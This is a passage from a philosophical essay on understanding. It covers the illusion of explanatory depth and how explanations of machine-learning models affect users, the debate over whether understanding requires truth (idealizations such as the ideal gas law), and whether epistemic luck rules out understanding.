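The illusion appears early. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, tested 48 children in each of kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. The second and fourth graders overrated their understanding of devices but not of procedures. Not expecting a test explains only part of the illusion. According to a passage from Rozenblit and Keil quoted in Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015), ratings still fell when the researchers warned people beforehand, though by less.

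People may overestimate their understanding partly because they do have some, and mistake it for more. Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that people think they know a helicopter in almost as much detail as a blueprint, when their picture is much coarser. A coarse picture is often good enough for everyday purposes. A cyclist needs to know that pushing the pedals moves the bicycle forward, but not where the chain goes. When psychologists ask people to draw a bicycle, many loop the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that physics learners make a similar mistake, assuming that if they understand what they can observe, they also understand the underlying mechanism.

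The high first ratings may be accurate. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean different things. Someone who asks this while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. If people first rate how well they can use a zipper and then, after writing an explanation, rate how well they know its mechanism, both ratings may be right.

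### How large the drop is, and what causes it

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this reading in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, which reports three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people recruited online. Participants rated their understanding of six items, tried to explain one of them, and then rated the six again. The first two experiments used devices from Rozenblit and Keil's list, and the third added snow, earthquakes and two economic questions. In the second and third experiments, the instructions before the first rating defined "understanding" as being able to describe each step and how it causes the next. A comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

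The table gives the average fall in ratings on the seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | Group that copied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 (from 3.99 to 3.60) | 0.54 (from 3.99 to 3.45) | no such group |
| Second | 0.36 (from 3.47 to 3.11) | 0.44 (from 3.47 to 3.03) | 0.19 (from 3.56 to 3.37) |
| Third | 0.21 (from 4.07 to 3.86) | 0.42 (from 4.01 to 3.59) | 0.15 (from 4.10 to 3.95) |

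Ratings fell even when people knew from the start what they were rating, so a change in the meaning of the question cannot fully explain the drop. But the drops were modest, and people who explained nothing also lowered their ratings. In the second experiment, their ratings fell about half as much as those of people who explained something. In the third, ratings of the explained item fell only slightly more than the copiers' ratings.

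After trying to explain a zipper, people also said that they understood snow less well (middle column). Meyers and colleagues suggest that people generalize from one failure and come to doubt their knowledge more broadly. The usual account of the illusion, that explaining a thing makes people notice gaps in their knowledge of that thing, doesn't explain this result, because writing about zippers doesn't reveal gaps in what people know about snow.

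Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, found the same spread with a different design, in which people rated their understanding of twelve devices but explained only six. Ratings fell even further for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, and the quality of people's explanations had no detectable effect on this. In a second experiment, people still rated their understanding somewhat lower a week later, both for new devices and for those they had explained. Wilson worries that Meyers and colleagues encouraged people to compare the items by having them redo all their ratings on one page.

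For the philosophical question, the spread to other topics is stronger evidence that the feeling is unreliable than the original result was. A person who has just written about zippers knows as much about snow as she did ten minutes earlier. If her sense of how well she understands snow has changed, it cannot have been correct both times, and something other than her understanding of snow changed it.

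Wilson also discusses regression to the mean as a statistical alternative to the illusion explanation. Ratings contain some random error, so unusually high ones tend to fall when people repeat them, and unusually low ones tend to rise. Regression alone would therefore not lower a whole group's average.

The drop in ratings may also have fewer consequences than psychologists once hoped. A 2013 study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people became more moderate politically after trying to explain how a policy would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three attempts to replicate this, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. People can apparently keep a strong opinion about a policy whether or not they think they could explain it.

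### Other people's understanding

We can also get the feeling from what other people understand. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb propose that people don't clearly separate their own knowledge from knowledge that others hold. For example, almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few can say what the body does with it. Sloman and Rabb told volunteers about made-up phenomena, and in some cases said that scientists understood them. In one experiment (Brown University, 2016), 257 volunteers read a brief description and were reminded that a description is not an explanation. They rated their own understanding at 2.10 on average if scientists supposedly understood the phenomenon, and at 1.90 if not. The difference is small, but the volunteers had learned nothing about how the phenomenon worked.

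Scientists also depend on one another's knowledge, and expertise doesn't seem to protect people completely from the illusion, since researchers have found it in experts too. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues from Keil's experiments that we should take seriously the possibility of similar illusions in science. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get, because people may feel they already know what they could easily look up. They may also mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they trust its source.

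### People who read explanations of a model

Explanations of machine-learning models raise the same problem, because the easiest way to evaluate one is to ask users whether it helped. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and users are told that the applicant's short credit history counted most. If a researcher asks them how well they understand the model, their answers measure the feeling of understanding. She can instead ask them to predict what the model would decide if the credit history were longer. Answering requires working out the effects of a change, an ability many philosophers associate with grasping.

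The researcher's scoring method also affects what such a question measures. Checking whether the user's answer follows from the explanation tests only the ability, while checking it against what the model does tests both the ability and the fit with the model. A user who reasons correctly from a misleading explanation will pass the first check and fail the second, much as the man with the arson story would. The researcher also needs to ask similar questions before users see the explanation, since they can often guess without it that a bank's model will prefer people who pay their debts.

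Michael Chromik and colleagues applied the idea of the illusion of explanatory depth to models in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). Their participants, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 online, had no technical background. They had to work out a model's overall behaviour from explanations of single outputs, which showed how much each input had pushed the output up or down. Their sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it. Such explanations could mislead people because an input that raised the output in one case may lower it in another.

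*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), an earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, directly compared the feeling of understanding with the ability to predict. It tested five ways of explaining models that classified texts or rows of a table. Some participants predicted a model's output for new inputs, and others predicted how its output would change when the researchers altered an input. Explanations clearly improved the predictions in only a few cases. Participants also rated the explanations, but Hase and Bansal did not find that the ratings predicted how much an explanation helped. A developer who chose the method users liked most would therefore have had little reason to expect it to be the most useful.

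People who can predict a model's output well may still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, many of whom used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some could see how the model weighted each feature of an apartment, while others saw only its estimates. People predicted the model's estimates best when it used few features and they could see the weights. But people who could see the weights were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

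Language models often explain their answers to users. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) examined how these explanations affect users' confidence in the answers. Participants read a model's answers to questions, with explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the model's default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Because the experiment measured confidence in answers, it is only indirect evidence about users' sense of understanding the model. A direct study would need to record, for the same users, how well they think they understand the model, what they infer from its explanation, and whether the model then behaves as they inferred.

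## Whether understanding requires truth

A man who wrongly blames an arsonist for burning down his house does not understand why it burned down, even if his explanation is coherent. Yet physicists understand a good deal about gases partly by using the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they had no size, although real molecules have a size. Some falsehoods therefore rule out understanding while others seem to help with it, and philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two kinds.

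### From strict to loose

Hardly anyone defends the strictest view, that a person understands a subject only if everything she believes about it is true. *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief* (Carter and Gordon 2016) points out that this view would disqualify an expert with a single false belief about a minor corner of her field. *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (Ross 2021) defends a more careful strict view, on which the expert may have her false belief, but her understanding includes only truths.

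Kvanvig is more lenient and thinks a person can understand a subject despite false beliefs at its periphery, as long as her central beliefs about it are true. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, gives the example of someone who thinks the socialist realism movement in Russian art began in 1931, when it actually began in 1932. He can still understand modern Russian history, but someone who thinks the Bolsheviks lost the civil war presumably can't.

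According to *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti 2023), Khalifa holds that someone at least minimally understands why something happened if she believes that a certain thing explains it and that belief is approximately true. The explanation must be approximately true, and what it cites must make a difference to the outcome. The explanation must also satisfy any reasonable demands about what sorts of things exist and meet the standards of its field, which in some fields allow idealizations. This view is quasi-factive because the explanatory relation has to hold, but some of the surrounding assumptions can be false. Suppose a baseball breaks a window while the players are shouting. Both the ball and the shouts make the glass vibrate, but only the ball makes a difference to whether it breaks. Someone who is wrong about how loudly the players shouted can still understand why the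 window broke. The labels are not settled, and Ross counts Khalifa among those sympathetic to a strict view.

Elgin allows falsehoods to be central to understanding. In *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023), she argues that science uses models, idealizations and distortions to give us an understanding of its subject matters, so this understanding cannot consist exclusively of true beliefs. Linda Zagzebski may go further, since she thinks the truth can hinder understanding. Near the earth's surface, an object falling in a vacuum gains about 32 feet per second of speed every second. This figure ignores the gravitational pull of everything except the earth, so it is not strictly true. Zagzebski thinks that for most purposes we understand falling objects better by believing this figure than by trying to take in the far more complicated truth.

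### Why "why" questions seem to need truth

Philosophers disagree much less about understanding-why. Alison Hills says that nobody can understand why something is the case if it isn't. For instance, nobody understands why the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, because it isn't. Most philosophers add that the explanation must also be correct. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, holds that to understand why a phenomenon occurs is to grasp a correct explanation of it.

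One reason for the greater agreement may be that a "why" question is narrow. A person can be wrong about a few of her many beliefs about thermodynamics and still understand it. But her understanding of why one house burned down may rest on a single explanation, and if that explanation is wrong, she has no other to rely on.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a dissenter, Lynne Rudder Baker, who holds that to understand why something happened is to know what it is and to make reasonable sense of it. The encyclopedia replies with the case of a man who believes he is psychic, sees a stranger trip, and concludes that he caused the fall. He has some evidence for his powers, because his friends and family think it kinder to play along. His explanation makes sense to him, but few people would say that he understands why the stranger fell. Baker could answer that the man is not being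 reasonable. But if his family deceived him thoroughly enough, his belief might become reasonable, and he would still be wrong about the fall.

### The child and the astronomers

Elgin's argument mostly concerns objectual understanding. One of her best-known examples comes from *Understanding and The Facts* (Elgin 2007). A second-grader has learned that human beings descended from apes. On a more sophisticated view, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. (Many biologists would now call that ancestor an ape, and humans too, so the example relies on a narrower use of the word.) The child's belief is false, and it is central to what she thinks about human evolution. Yet she has some grasp of the subject, and certainly a better one than a child who thinks that humans did not evolve. Kvanvig seems committed to saying that she does not understand human evolution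 at all.

Elgin's other example comes from astronomy. Copernicus held that the earth travels around the sun in a circle, and Kepler improved on this by making the orbit an ellipse. Astronomers have since given up absolute space, so they no longer say without qualification that the earth goes around the sun, but describe how the two move relative to each other. Elgin says that we understood the motion of the planets better after each step, although nobody claims that science has reached the final truth about it. If false central beliefs ruled out understanding, Copernicus would have had none, so he could not have understood the planets better than Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre.

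A defender of the view that understanding requires truth might say that we credit Copernicus with understanding only as a courtesy, but Gordon rejects this because the intellectual gain was real. A more tempting reply is that each theory came closer to the truth than the last. Ross thinks this concedes too much, since a theory can be closer to the truth than its rival and still be false. The reply also doesn't cover every advance. Astronomers plausibly made progress when they stopped explaining the movements of the heavens by the will of the gods and adopted a model with the earth at the centre, although it isn't even approximately true that the sun revolves around a motionless earth.

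### What an ideal gas displays

Unlike the child and Copernicus, who believed their falsehoods, scientists who use the ideal gas law know that it is an idealization. The law is usually written PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules), T its temperature above absolute zero, and R a constant that is the same for every gas.

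Physicists can derive the ideal gas law by adding up the forces that molecules exert when they hit the walls of a container. Nawar's *Veritism refuted?* (2019) separates the true parts of this derivation from the false ones. Molecules do collide with the walls, and these collisions produce the pressure. But the derivation also falsely treats the molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up no space and do not attract one another. Elgin concludes that the law describes a gas that could not exist.

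Elgin calls such idealizations felicitous falsehoods, and explains their value through exemplification, a notion she takes from Nelson Goodman. A sample exemplifies a property if it has the property and also refers to it. A paint shop's colour card has a colour, a size and a price, but a customer uses it to learn about the colour and ignores the rest. Similarly, the ideal gas shares with real gases a relation between pressure, volume and temperature, and the model draws attention to this relation by leaving out nearly everything else. Unlike a colour card, an ideal gas doesn't exist, so it is unclear how it can have any properties to display. Elgin's basic claim, that the model picks out a relation that real gases also exhibit, can survive this difficulty.

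We can see what the model picks out by comparing it with the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of gas, the equation is:

P = RT / (V − b) − a / V²

The constant b corrects for the space the molecules take up, which raises the pressure, and the constant a corrects for their attraction, which lowers it. For nitrogen, a is about 1.39 L²·atm and b is about 0.0391 L. At 300 K (about 27 °C), RT is 24.62 L·atm for one mole. The table gives the pressure in atmospheres when the mole of nitrogen fills 24.6 L and when it is compressed to a hundredth of that volume.

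| Volume | Ideal gas law | Correction for size | Correction for attraction | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.0007 | +0.0016 | −0.0023 | 1.0000 |
| 0.246 litres | 100.1 | +18.9 | −23.0 | 96.0 |

In the larger container, the two equations differ by about 0.07%. In the smaller one, they differ by about 4%.

The ideal gas law makes it obvious that pressure depends only on how many molecules there are, how hot they are and how much room they have, not on whether the gas is nitrogen or helium. This is hard to see from the van der Waals equation, because a and b have different values for each gas, and a person has to look them up even in the first row, where they hardly affect the answer.

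The ideal gas law also leaves out the effects of molecular size and attraction. In the smaller container, each effect is around a fifth of the total pressure, and the final difference is small only because they act in opposite directions. Someone who knew only the ideal gas law could not learn this from a pressure gauge. As Elgin points out, the van der Waals equation is an idealization too. At this temperature and density, the measured pressure of nitrogen is closer to the ideal gas law's figure than to the van der Waals one, and within about 1% of it.

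Elgin also argues for preferring the simpler law because a more detailed equation can mislead listeners. They will assume that all its terms matter, even when the extra ones make no difference. Nawar replies that the speaker can add that the extra terms don't matter at low pressure. He also thinks that Elgin's argument concerns how people communicate their understanding, not what they understand, so it doesn't apply to a chemist calculating alone.

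This seems right, but it doesn't answer the argument from exemplification, because the chemist might still fail to notice what all gases have in common if she always worked with a and b. Strevens offers defenders of truth a better answer. On his view, a model that sets the attraction between molecules to zero correctly represents attraction as making no difference to the behaviour it explains. If so, the chemist learns the truth that attraction doesn't matter here, rather than the falsehood that there is none.

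### Accepting a law without believing it

Duncan Pritchard points out that scientists need not believe an idealization to use it. They can accept the ideal gas law in a calculation while knowing that no gas fits it exactly. On this view they have no false beliefs about gases, so the example doesn't show that false beliefs can be part of understanding. We would think less of a scientist's understanding if she thought the law described gases exactly.

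Elgin grants this. In her view, the attitude involved in understanding is acceptance, which means being willing and able to take something as a premise or a basis for action when one's aims are cognitive. The disagreement is then about whether the falsehoods that scientists accept are part of their understanding or only tools for reaching it. Nawar thinks they are only tools. He argues that someone who thinks truth is the basic epistemic good can recommend accepting a falsehood if it leads to true beliefs.

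Gordon describes a case that makes it harder to say what acceptance is. Stella, a creationist, teaches graduate seminars on evolution. She knows the theory thoroughly and uses it expertly, but thinks it is false. Gordon finds it plausible that Stella understands evolution, but doubts that she accepts it in Elgin's sense, because she acts as if it were true only in the classroom. But a physicist also uses the ideal gas law only in certain settings, dropping it when the pressure gets too high. If Stella's use of evolution is too limited to count as acceptance, the physicist's use of the gas law may be too.

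In any case, Pritchard's reply doesn't help with the child or with Copernicus, who believed what they said.

### Extracting truths from falsehoods

A more general reply is that falsehoods help us by leading us to truths, and that only the truths belong to our understanding. *Introduction to the topical collection "True enough?"* (Malfatti 2020) reports that Insa Lawler compares a felicitous falsehood to a ladder, which we may need to climb a wall but don't have to take with us once we are at the top. Collin Rice similarly holds that scientists use inaccurate models to extract true information about what depends on what.

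Ross applies this idea to people who don't realize that what they have been told is false. A stranger in a London bar says that he is from Helsinki, when he is really from Espoo, the city next door. The bartender now has a false belief, but he has also learned that the man is Finnish and is used to cold winters, which he might not have gathered from the name "Espoo". In the same way, a child who hears that humans descended from apes will usually come to believe several things that are at least roughly true: that humans had non-human ancestors, that some of these ancestors were hairy and sometimes walked on two legs, that humans and apes have a lot in common, and that humans became what they are by gradual change.

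Ross has two arguments that these truths account for all of the child's understanding. The first is that our judgements of understanding vary with them. Two children might both believe that humans descended from apes, but one thinks it happened gradually, while the other thinks it happened in a single night. The first child clearly understands evolution better, although both hold the same false belief.

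Ross's other argument concerns two children who hold all the true beliefs on the list and are alike in every other way. One of them then comes to believe that humans descended from apes, and learns nothing else. Ross thinks this child understands evolution no better than before.

An obvious objection is that the new belief might enable her to work out further truths. Ross answers, following Paulina Sliwa, that until she does, she has only the capacity to understand more. But philosophers who identify grasping with an ability will reject this answer, because they think being able to deal with new questions is already part of understanding. Ross would do better to say that a true belief could give her the same ability. If someone asks her why a chimpanzee's hand looks so much like hers, she can answer just as well from the belief that humans and chimpanzees are related.

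The same approach works for at least some scientific models. Crows on Mandarte Island in British Columbia feed on whelks, which they open by dropping onto rocks. They choose large whelks, drop them from about five metres, and keep dropping the same one until it breaks. A biologist's model shows that this strategy gives the crows roughly the best return for their effort. The model treats all flight as horizontal, even though flying upwards takes more energy, and assigns every crow the same rate of energy use. A reader can miss both simplifications and still learn from the model that large whelks contain more food and break more easily, and that five metres is a good compromise between the effort of flying and the chance of breaking the shell.

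This reply is more convincing than the claim that idealizations are approximately true. Some models in population biology assume an infinite population, and no finite number is approximately infinite. But a biologist can extract from such a model the truth that chance fluctuations make little difference in a large population. The reply does assume that we can tell which parts of a model are idealized. Where scientists disagree about that, they will also disagree about which truths to extract, and so about what anyone has understood.

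Elgin can still say that people often need a false simplification to reach understanding. Most second-graders would get much less out of hearing about a "common hominid ancestor". Ross agrees, but adds that this concerns how the child came to understand, not what her understanding consists of.

### Coherent delusions

The most common objection to views that don't require truth is that they attribute understanding to too many people. Carter and Gordon argue that if none of a person's beliefs about a subject had to be true, someone with an elaborate and consistent delusion about it would understand it. Two people could even understand a subject equally well while each denied everything the other believed. We also treat the facts as relevant when we disagree about who understands something. Suppose you think a friend understands quantum mechanics, and I discover that all the books he learned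 it from were shams. I will say that he doesn't understand it, and you will probably agree.

These are serious problems for anyone who requires only that a person's beliefs fit together. They are less clearly problems for Elgin, who says that a well-made conspiracy theory is not acceptable just because its parts support one another. In *True Enough* (2017), she holds that understanding must be grounded in fact, and she calls the connection between an account and the facts its "tether". The ideal gas law has a tether because it gives nearly the right pressure for nitrogen in a large container, while the deluded person's story has none. Elgin still has to explain how strong the tether must be, and her answer depends partly on her account of reflective equilibrium.

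We can understand a false theory, as many high-school students understand Ptolemy's astronomy. Carter and Gordon attribute this to the student's true belief that, according to Ptolemy, the sun goes around the earth. They conclude that a student who believed the theory itself would not understand it. This goes too far, since it implies that Ptolemy didn't understand his own theory. It would be better to say that Ptolemy understood his theory but misunderstood the solar system.

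### Comparing how well people understand

In *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin*, Bengson (2020) objects that Elgin's view makes a range of simple comparisons of understanding impossible. One possible difficulty is that if truth is not the measure, we need some other reason to say that Kepler understood the planets better than Copernicus did. Elgin can say that Kepler's account supports better inferences and predictions. But some accounts are better for one purpose and worse for another. One engineer might think about gases mainly in terms of the ideal gas law, and another in terms of the van der Waals equation. Asked which of them understands gases better, Elgin may have to say that it depends on what they want to know.

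That reply may be correct, and her opponents don't have a much simpler one. They can't just count true beliefs because, as Elgin points out, anyone can collect as many truths as they like by repeatedly adding two to a number. Pritchard answers in *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry* that a person who loves the truth doesn't value all truths equally, because some put us in much closer contact with reality than others. This is sensible, but it means that defenders of truth also need a way to weigh one truth against another.

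Rancourt (2014), in *Better understanding through falsehood*, argues for Elgin's side. He claims that, by the standards people use to compare degrees of understanding in everyday life, in schools and in psychology, a person's understanding can increase while her beliefs become less accurate overall. Ross could accept this result, because a person might gain several false beliefs that do little harm along with one truth that helps a great deal.

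### Which beliefs are central

Kvanvig's position avoids many of these problems. It excludes the deluded person, who is bound to have some false central beliefs, and it allows experts to make small mistakes. But it needs an account of which beliefs are central, and Kvanvig himself has worried about the distinction. It also seems harsh to deny that someone understands a very large subject because of one false central belief, when all her other beliefs about it are true.

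Gordon proposes that a belief is central to a person's understanding of a subject if being wrong about it would make her much less reliable when she makes predictions or works with information about that subject. Suppose you believe that your relative Abel committed a series of murders, and he turns out to be innocent. You would have to revise many of your beliefs about his character and his reasons for acting, so the belief that he is a murderer is central to your understanding of him. A belief about the date of an art movement, by contrast, is not central to anyone's understanding of modern Russia.

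Gordon uses this test to answer Elgin's argument about Copernicus. She grants that Copernicus didn't understand the cosmos, but points out that nobody else does either, since about 70% of it is thought to consist of dark energy. He did understand the relationship between the earth and the sun. His mistake about absolute space was not central to that understanding, because he could still make good predictions about the relationship.

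This deals with absolute space but not with the circle, since the shape of the earth's orbit is surely part of its relationship to the sun. Gordon could say that this mistake did little harm either. The earth's distance from the sun never differs from its average by more than about 2%, so a circle is nearly right. But if Copernicus had thought the orbit was long and narrow, like a comet's, his predictions would have been badly wrong. Whether a belief about the orbit's shape passes Gordon's test therefore depends on how wrong it is and on what the person wants to predict. A Kvanvig-style view that includes the test will allow false beliefs about important matters as long as they are close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand, which is very nearly what Elgin means by "true enough".

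## Ability, luck and credit

A person can have true beliefs about a subject and see how they fit together, yet be right by accident. Such accidents seem to rule out knowledge, as they did for Smith, who was right about the ten coins only because of the coins in his own pocket. If they don't also rule out understanding, a person can understand why something happened without knowing why, and understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

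### Two lucky learners

Kvanvig's best-known example concerns a man who reads about the Comanche's dominance of the southern plains of North America, which lasted until the late nineteenth century. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the man's history book is full of errors, but he has dyslexia and, by an extraordinary coincidence, misreads every error as a truth. For example, if the book dates an 1874 battle to 1847, he transposes the digits. He ends up with an accurate account of why the Comanche dominated the plains, and he sees how its parts are connected. Nothing he has noticed gives him reason to doubt the book.

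Kvanvig thinks that this reader understands. He requires the reader's beliefs to be true and to fit his evidence, but he doesn't require the evidence to have reached the reader reliably. Kvanvig says that we care whether the link between mind and world is accidental when we ask whether someone knows something, but how well he has combined pieces of information into a whole when we ask whether he understands it. Kvanvig grants that the reader is lucky to understand, but the reader can still understand, just as someone who is lucky enough to win the lottery is still rich.

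In Pritchard's example, a man comes home to find his house in flames and asks a firefighter what caused the fire. She correctly tells him that it was faulty wiring. Most of the other people in firefighters' uniforms are on their way to a costume party, and any of them would have given him a false answer. Pritchard thinks the man understands why his house is burning but doesn't know why, because he could easily have asked one of them instead. In a second version, the man does ask a partygoer, who by chance gives the right explanation. Pritchard thinks that in this case the man neither knows nor understands why his house is burning.

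Pritchard treats the two versions differently because they involve different kinds of luck. In Gettier luck, also called intervening luck, something breaks the normal connection between a belief and the fact it concerns, but the belief is true anyway. Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, gives Roderick Chisholm's example of a shepherd who mistakes a shaggy dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the pasture. There is one, hidden behind the dog. In environmental luck, the connection is intact, but the person could easily have formed a false belief in those surroundings. Alvin Goldman's standard example is a driver who sees a real barn in a county where most apparent barns are façades.

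The man who asks the partygoer has Gettier luck, and so does the reader who misreads his book. In an earlier version of Kvanvig's example, which Grimm discusses, the reader has environmental luck because his book is accurate but most of the others within reach are full of errors. Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and Understanding*, suggests that Kvanvig came to see both kinds of luck as harmless because he didn't distinguish them.

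The table shows who thinks a person can understand something despite each kind of luck.

| | Gettier luck | Environmental luck |
|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig | Yes | Yes |
| Pritchard, Hills | No | Yes |
| Grimm, Khalifa, Kelp | No | No |

The last row simplifies a little. Grimm claims that luck rules out understanding whenever it rules out knowledge, but thinks some environmental luck rules out neither. Khalifa allows that a person might have some understanding despite environmental luck, but thinks it would always be worse than the understanding that knowledge provides.

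### Right answers from bad sources

Suppose Albert finds a broken vase. His roommate Stan remembers little of the night before and believes he broke it himself, so he makes up a story in which the dog bumped into the table. In fact, that is what happened. Albert believes Stan, and can work out that the vase wouldn't have broken if the dog had been outside. Grimm, who offers this as a variant of a case about hallucination, thinks Albert still doesn't understand why the vase fell.

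Grimm makes the same point about books. A historian might decide, after looking at a single society, that barter makes people cunning and competitive, and that this is why the Comanche won their battles. Even if he happens to be right, he doesn't understand their success, and it is hard to see how his readers could come to understand it from his book. Another author might make up a list of claims that all turn out to be true, and leave his readers to construct the explanation. Grimm grants that a reader who did so would have accomplished something, but he thinks that understanding the Comanche takes a less accidental connection to them.

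Kvanvig's best reply is that the lucky reader can answer questions about the Comanche as well as someone who learned the same things from a good book, so an examiner testing their grasp of the subject would have to give them the same mark. Grimm also argues that if shoddy research could produce understanding, we would hardly need careful historians. But we would still need them, because shoddy research is rarely right.

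Neither side can refute the other. The lucky reader is in the right cognitive state and his beliefs fit the world, so the question is whether the epistemic achievement requires anything more. Grimm's examples make it natural to say that it does, but they don't explain why a bad source should prevent understanding as well as knowledge. Someone who doesn't share his verdict on Albert has little reason to change her mind.

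### One honest source among many

Environmental luck gives Pritchard a stronger case. The owner of the burning house has all the true beliefs he needs, and he acquired his understanding "in the right fashion" (Pritchard's phrase, quoted by Khalifa), from a firefighter who knew what she was talking about. What the partygoers would have told him doesn't seem to matter.

One could resist this conclusion by saying that he also knows. Grimm cites John Hawthorne's example of six children who each pick a book at random to look up the capital of Austria. Only one of the books says "Vienna". When Hawthorne asks people which of the children knows the capital, they choose the child with that book rather than saying that none does. Grimm points out that they might be less generous if the child had just read and believed twenty other books full of falsehoods about capitals. But he thinks we would also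 hesitate to say that someone understood the Comanche if she had just read and believed twenty worthless books on other subjects. Our judgements about knowledge and understanding seem to change together.

Khalifa explains why the owner may know what caused the fire. If the driver had looked at a façade, she would have formed the same belief, that there is a barn in the field, and it would have been false. If the owner had asked a partygoer, he would have formed a different belief, for instance that an arsonist started the fire. He was lucky in the evidence he got, and Pritchard himself accepts that this kind of luck is compatible with knowledge. In an example from Robert Nozick, a bystander knows that Jesse James robbed a bank because he recognized him when James's mask slipped, although he would have seen nothing from somewhere else.

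Khalifa constructs a fairer test, which holds the evidence fixed. Fiona, a firefighter, examines the embers of a house and correctly concludes that a faulty breaker box caused the fire. A grounding wire happened to short at the same moment. If the wire had caused the fire, she would have found the same traces and still blamed the breaker box. Khalifa argues that understanding requires an ability to rule out rival explanations that could easily have been true, since otherwise the resulting belief isn't safe. By that standard, Fiona does worse than her colleague Keisha, who recognizes that the wire could have been responsible and leaves the question open.

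In *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*, Belkoniene (2022) objects that Fiona may have been careless. An experienced firefighter should have thought of the wire, so her belief may not even be justified. He therefore changes the example. The city has decided to fit every house with new wires that cannot short, and Fiona has helped to install some of them. Unknown to her, this is the only house that still has the old kind. Another colleague, Carmen, knows about the old wires and rules them out with a voltmeter. Fiona's conclusion is now reasonable but still true only by luck, and Belkoniene thinks that she understands the fire as well as Carmen does.

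This seems right if the question is why the house burned down, because the wire played no part in that. But Carmen does understand better how dangerous the house was.

Grimm has an example that favours the other side. Becky watches a blacksmith strike a chestnut on his anvil, and it shatters. His usual trick is to heat the anvil until the chestnut is about to explode by itself, and to time his swing so that the hammer only grazes it. Today he forgot to heat the anvil, so Becky is right that the blow shattered the chestnut. If she stayed, she would give the same explanation for every later chestnut and be wrong each time. Grimm concludes that she doesn't understand why this one shattered either.

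Belkoniene replies that Becky does understand why this chestnut shattered, and that her mistake is about which other chestnuts are like it. He says much the same about Kenneth Boyd's example of Claudius, who correctly concludes that a faulty breaker box let the wires in one burning house overheat. Claudius does not know that every other house in the city has a newer kind of breaker box, which starts fires by sparking when faulty, so he would be wrong about what caused his neighbours' fires.

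Belkoniene compares Claudius to the scientists who explained why crystals produce sharp diffraction patterns when waves such as X-rays pass through them. Their explanation was that the atoms in a crystal form a unit that repeats in every direction. In 1984 Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported a material that produced sharp patterns without any such repetition. The old explanation covered fewer materials than scientists had thought, but it was still correct for ordinary crystals, and the discovery didn't show that scientists had misunderstood those.

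The comparison helps Belkoniene, although it isn't exact. The scientists' explanation was right for nearly all the crystals they had encountered, while Claudius's is wrong for all his neighbours' fires and Becky's is wrong for nearly all the chestnuts in the shop. Still, the number of other chestnuts Becky would get wrong seems to matter to how well she understands the blacksmith's act, and much less to whether she understands what happened to this chestnut.

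Belkoniene is less sure about Gettier luck. He thinks it is in principle compatible with understanding, but that a person subject to such luck never understands as well as she could.

### Misleading evidence

Later evidence can also undermine knowledge. Suppose a mechanic correctly tells you how a car engine works. You then hear from somebody you trust that she is a fraud. This is false, but you can't tell. Many philosophers would say that if you go on believing her, you no longer know how the engine works, because you are ignoring a good reason for doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Finnur Dellsén argues that you still understand the engine, because you grasp how it works and it really does work that way. Hills also thinks that counterevidence affects knowledge and understanding differently.

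Dellsén's claim is plausible because the rumour doesn't take away any of your abilities. You can still work out what will happen if a spark plug fails. A critic could reply that you ought to stop trusting your account of the engine, and that someone who clings to an account against her evidence hasn't succeeded in the way that understanding requires. Kvanvig seems committed to something like this reply, since he requires a person's grasp to fit the evidence she has. He is therefore stricter than Dellsén about evidence, though more permissive about luck.

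### How other people judge the cases

Much of this debate consists of philosophers reporting what seems natural to say, so it would help to know whether other people agree. In *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo investigated how people attribute knowledge and understanding when a belief is accidentally true, as when a stopped watch happens to show the right time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this study and another by Carter and colleagues (2019) as finding mixed support for the idea that understanding is compatible with luck.

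People's judgments about the burning house would support Pritchard only if most people said that the owner understands why it is burning but doesn't know why. They may instead say that he both understands and knows, as people did about knowledge in Hawthorne's case of the child with the right book, which would favour Grimm. Even a result that supported Pritchard would show only how people use the two words, and they might use "understand" loosely, as they use "know" loosely when they say that they just knew their team would win.

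### Why an achievement might be worth having

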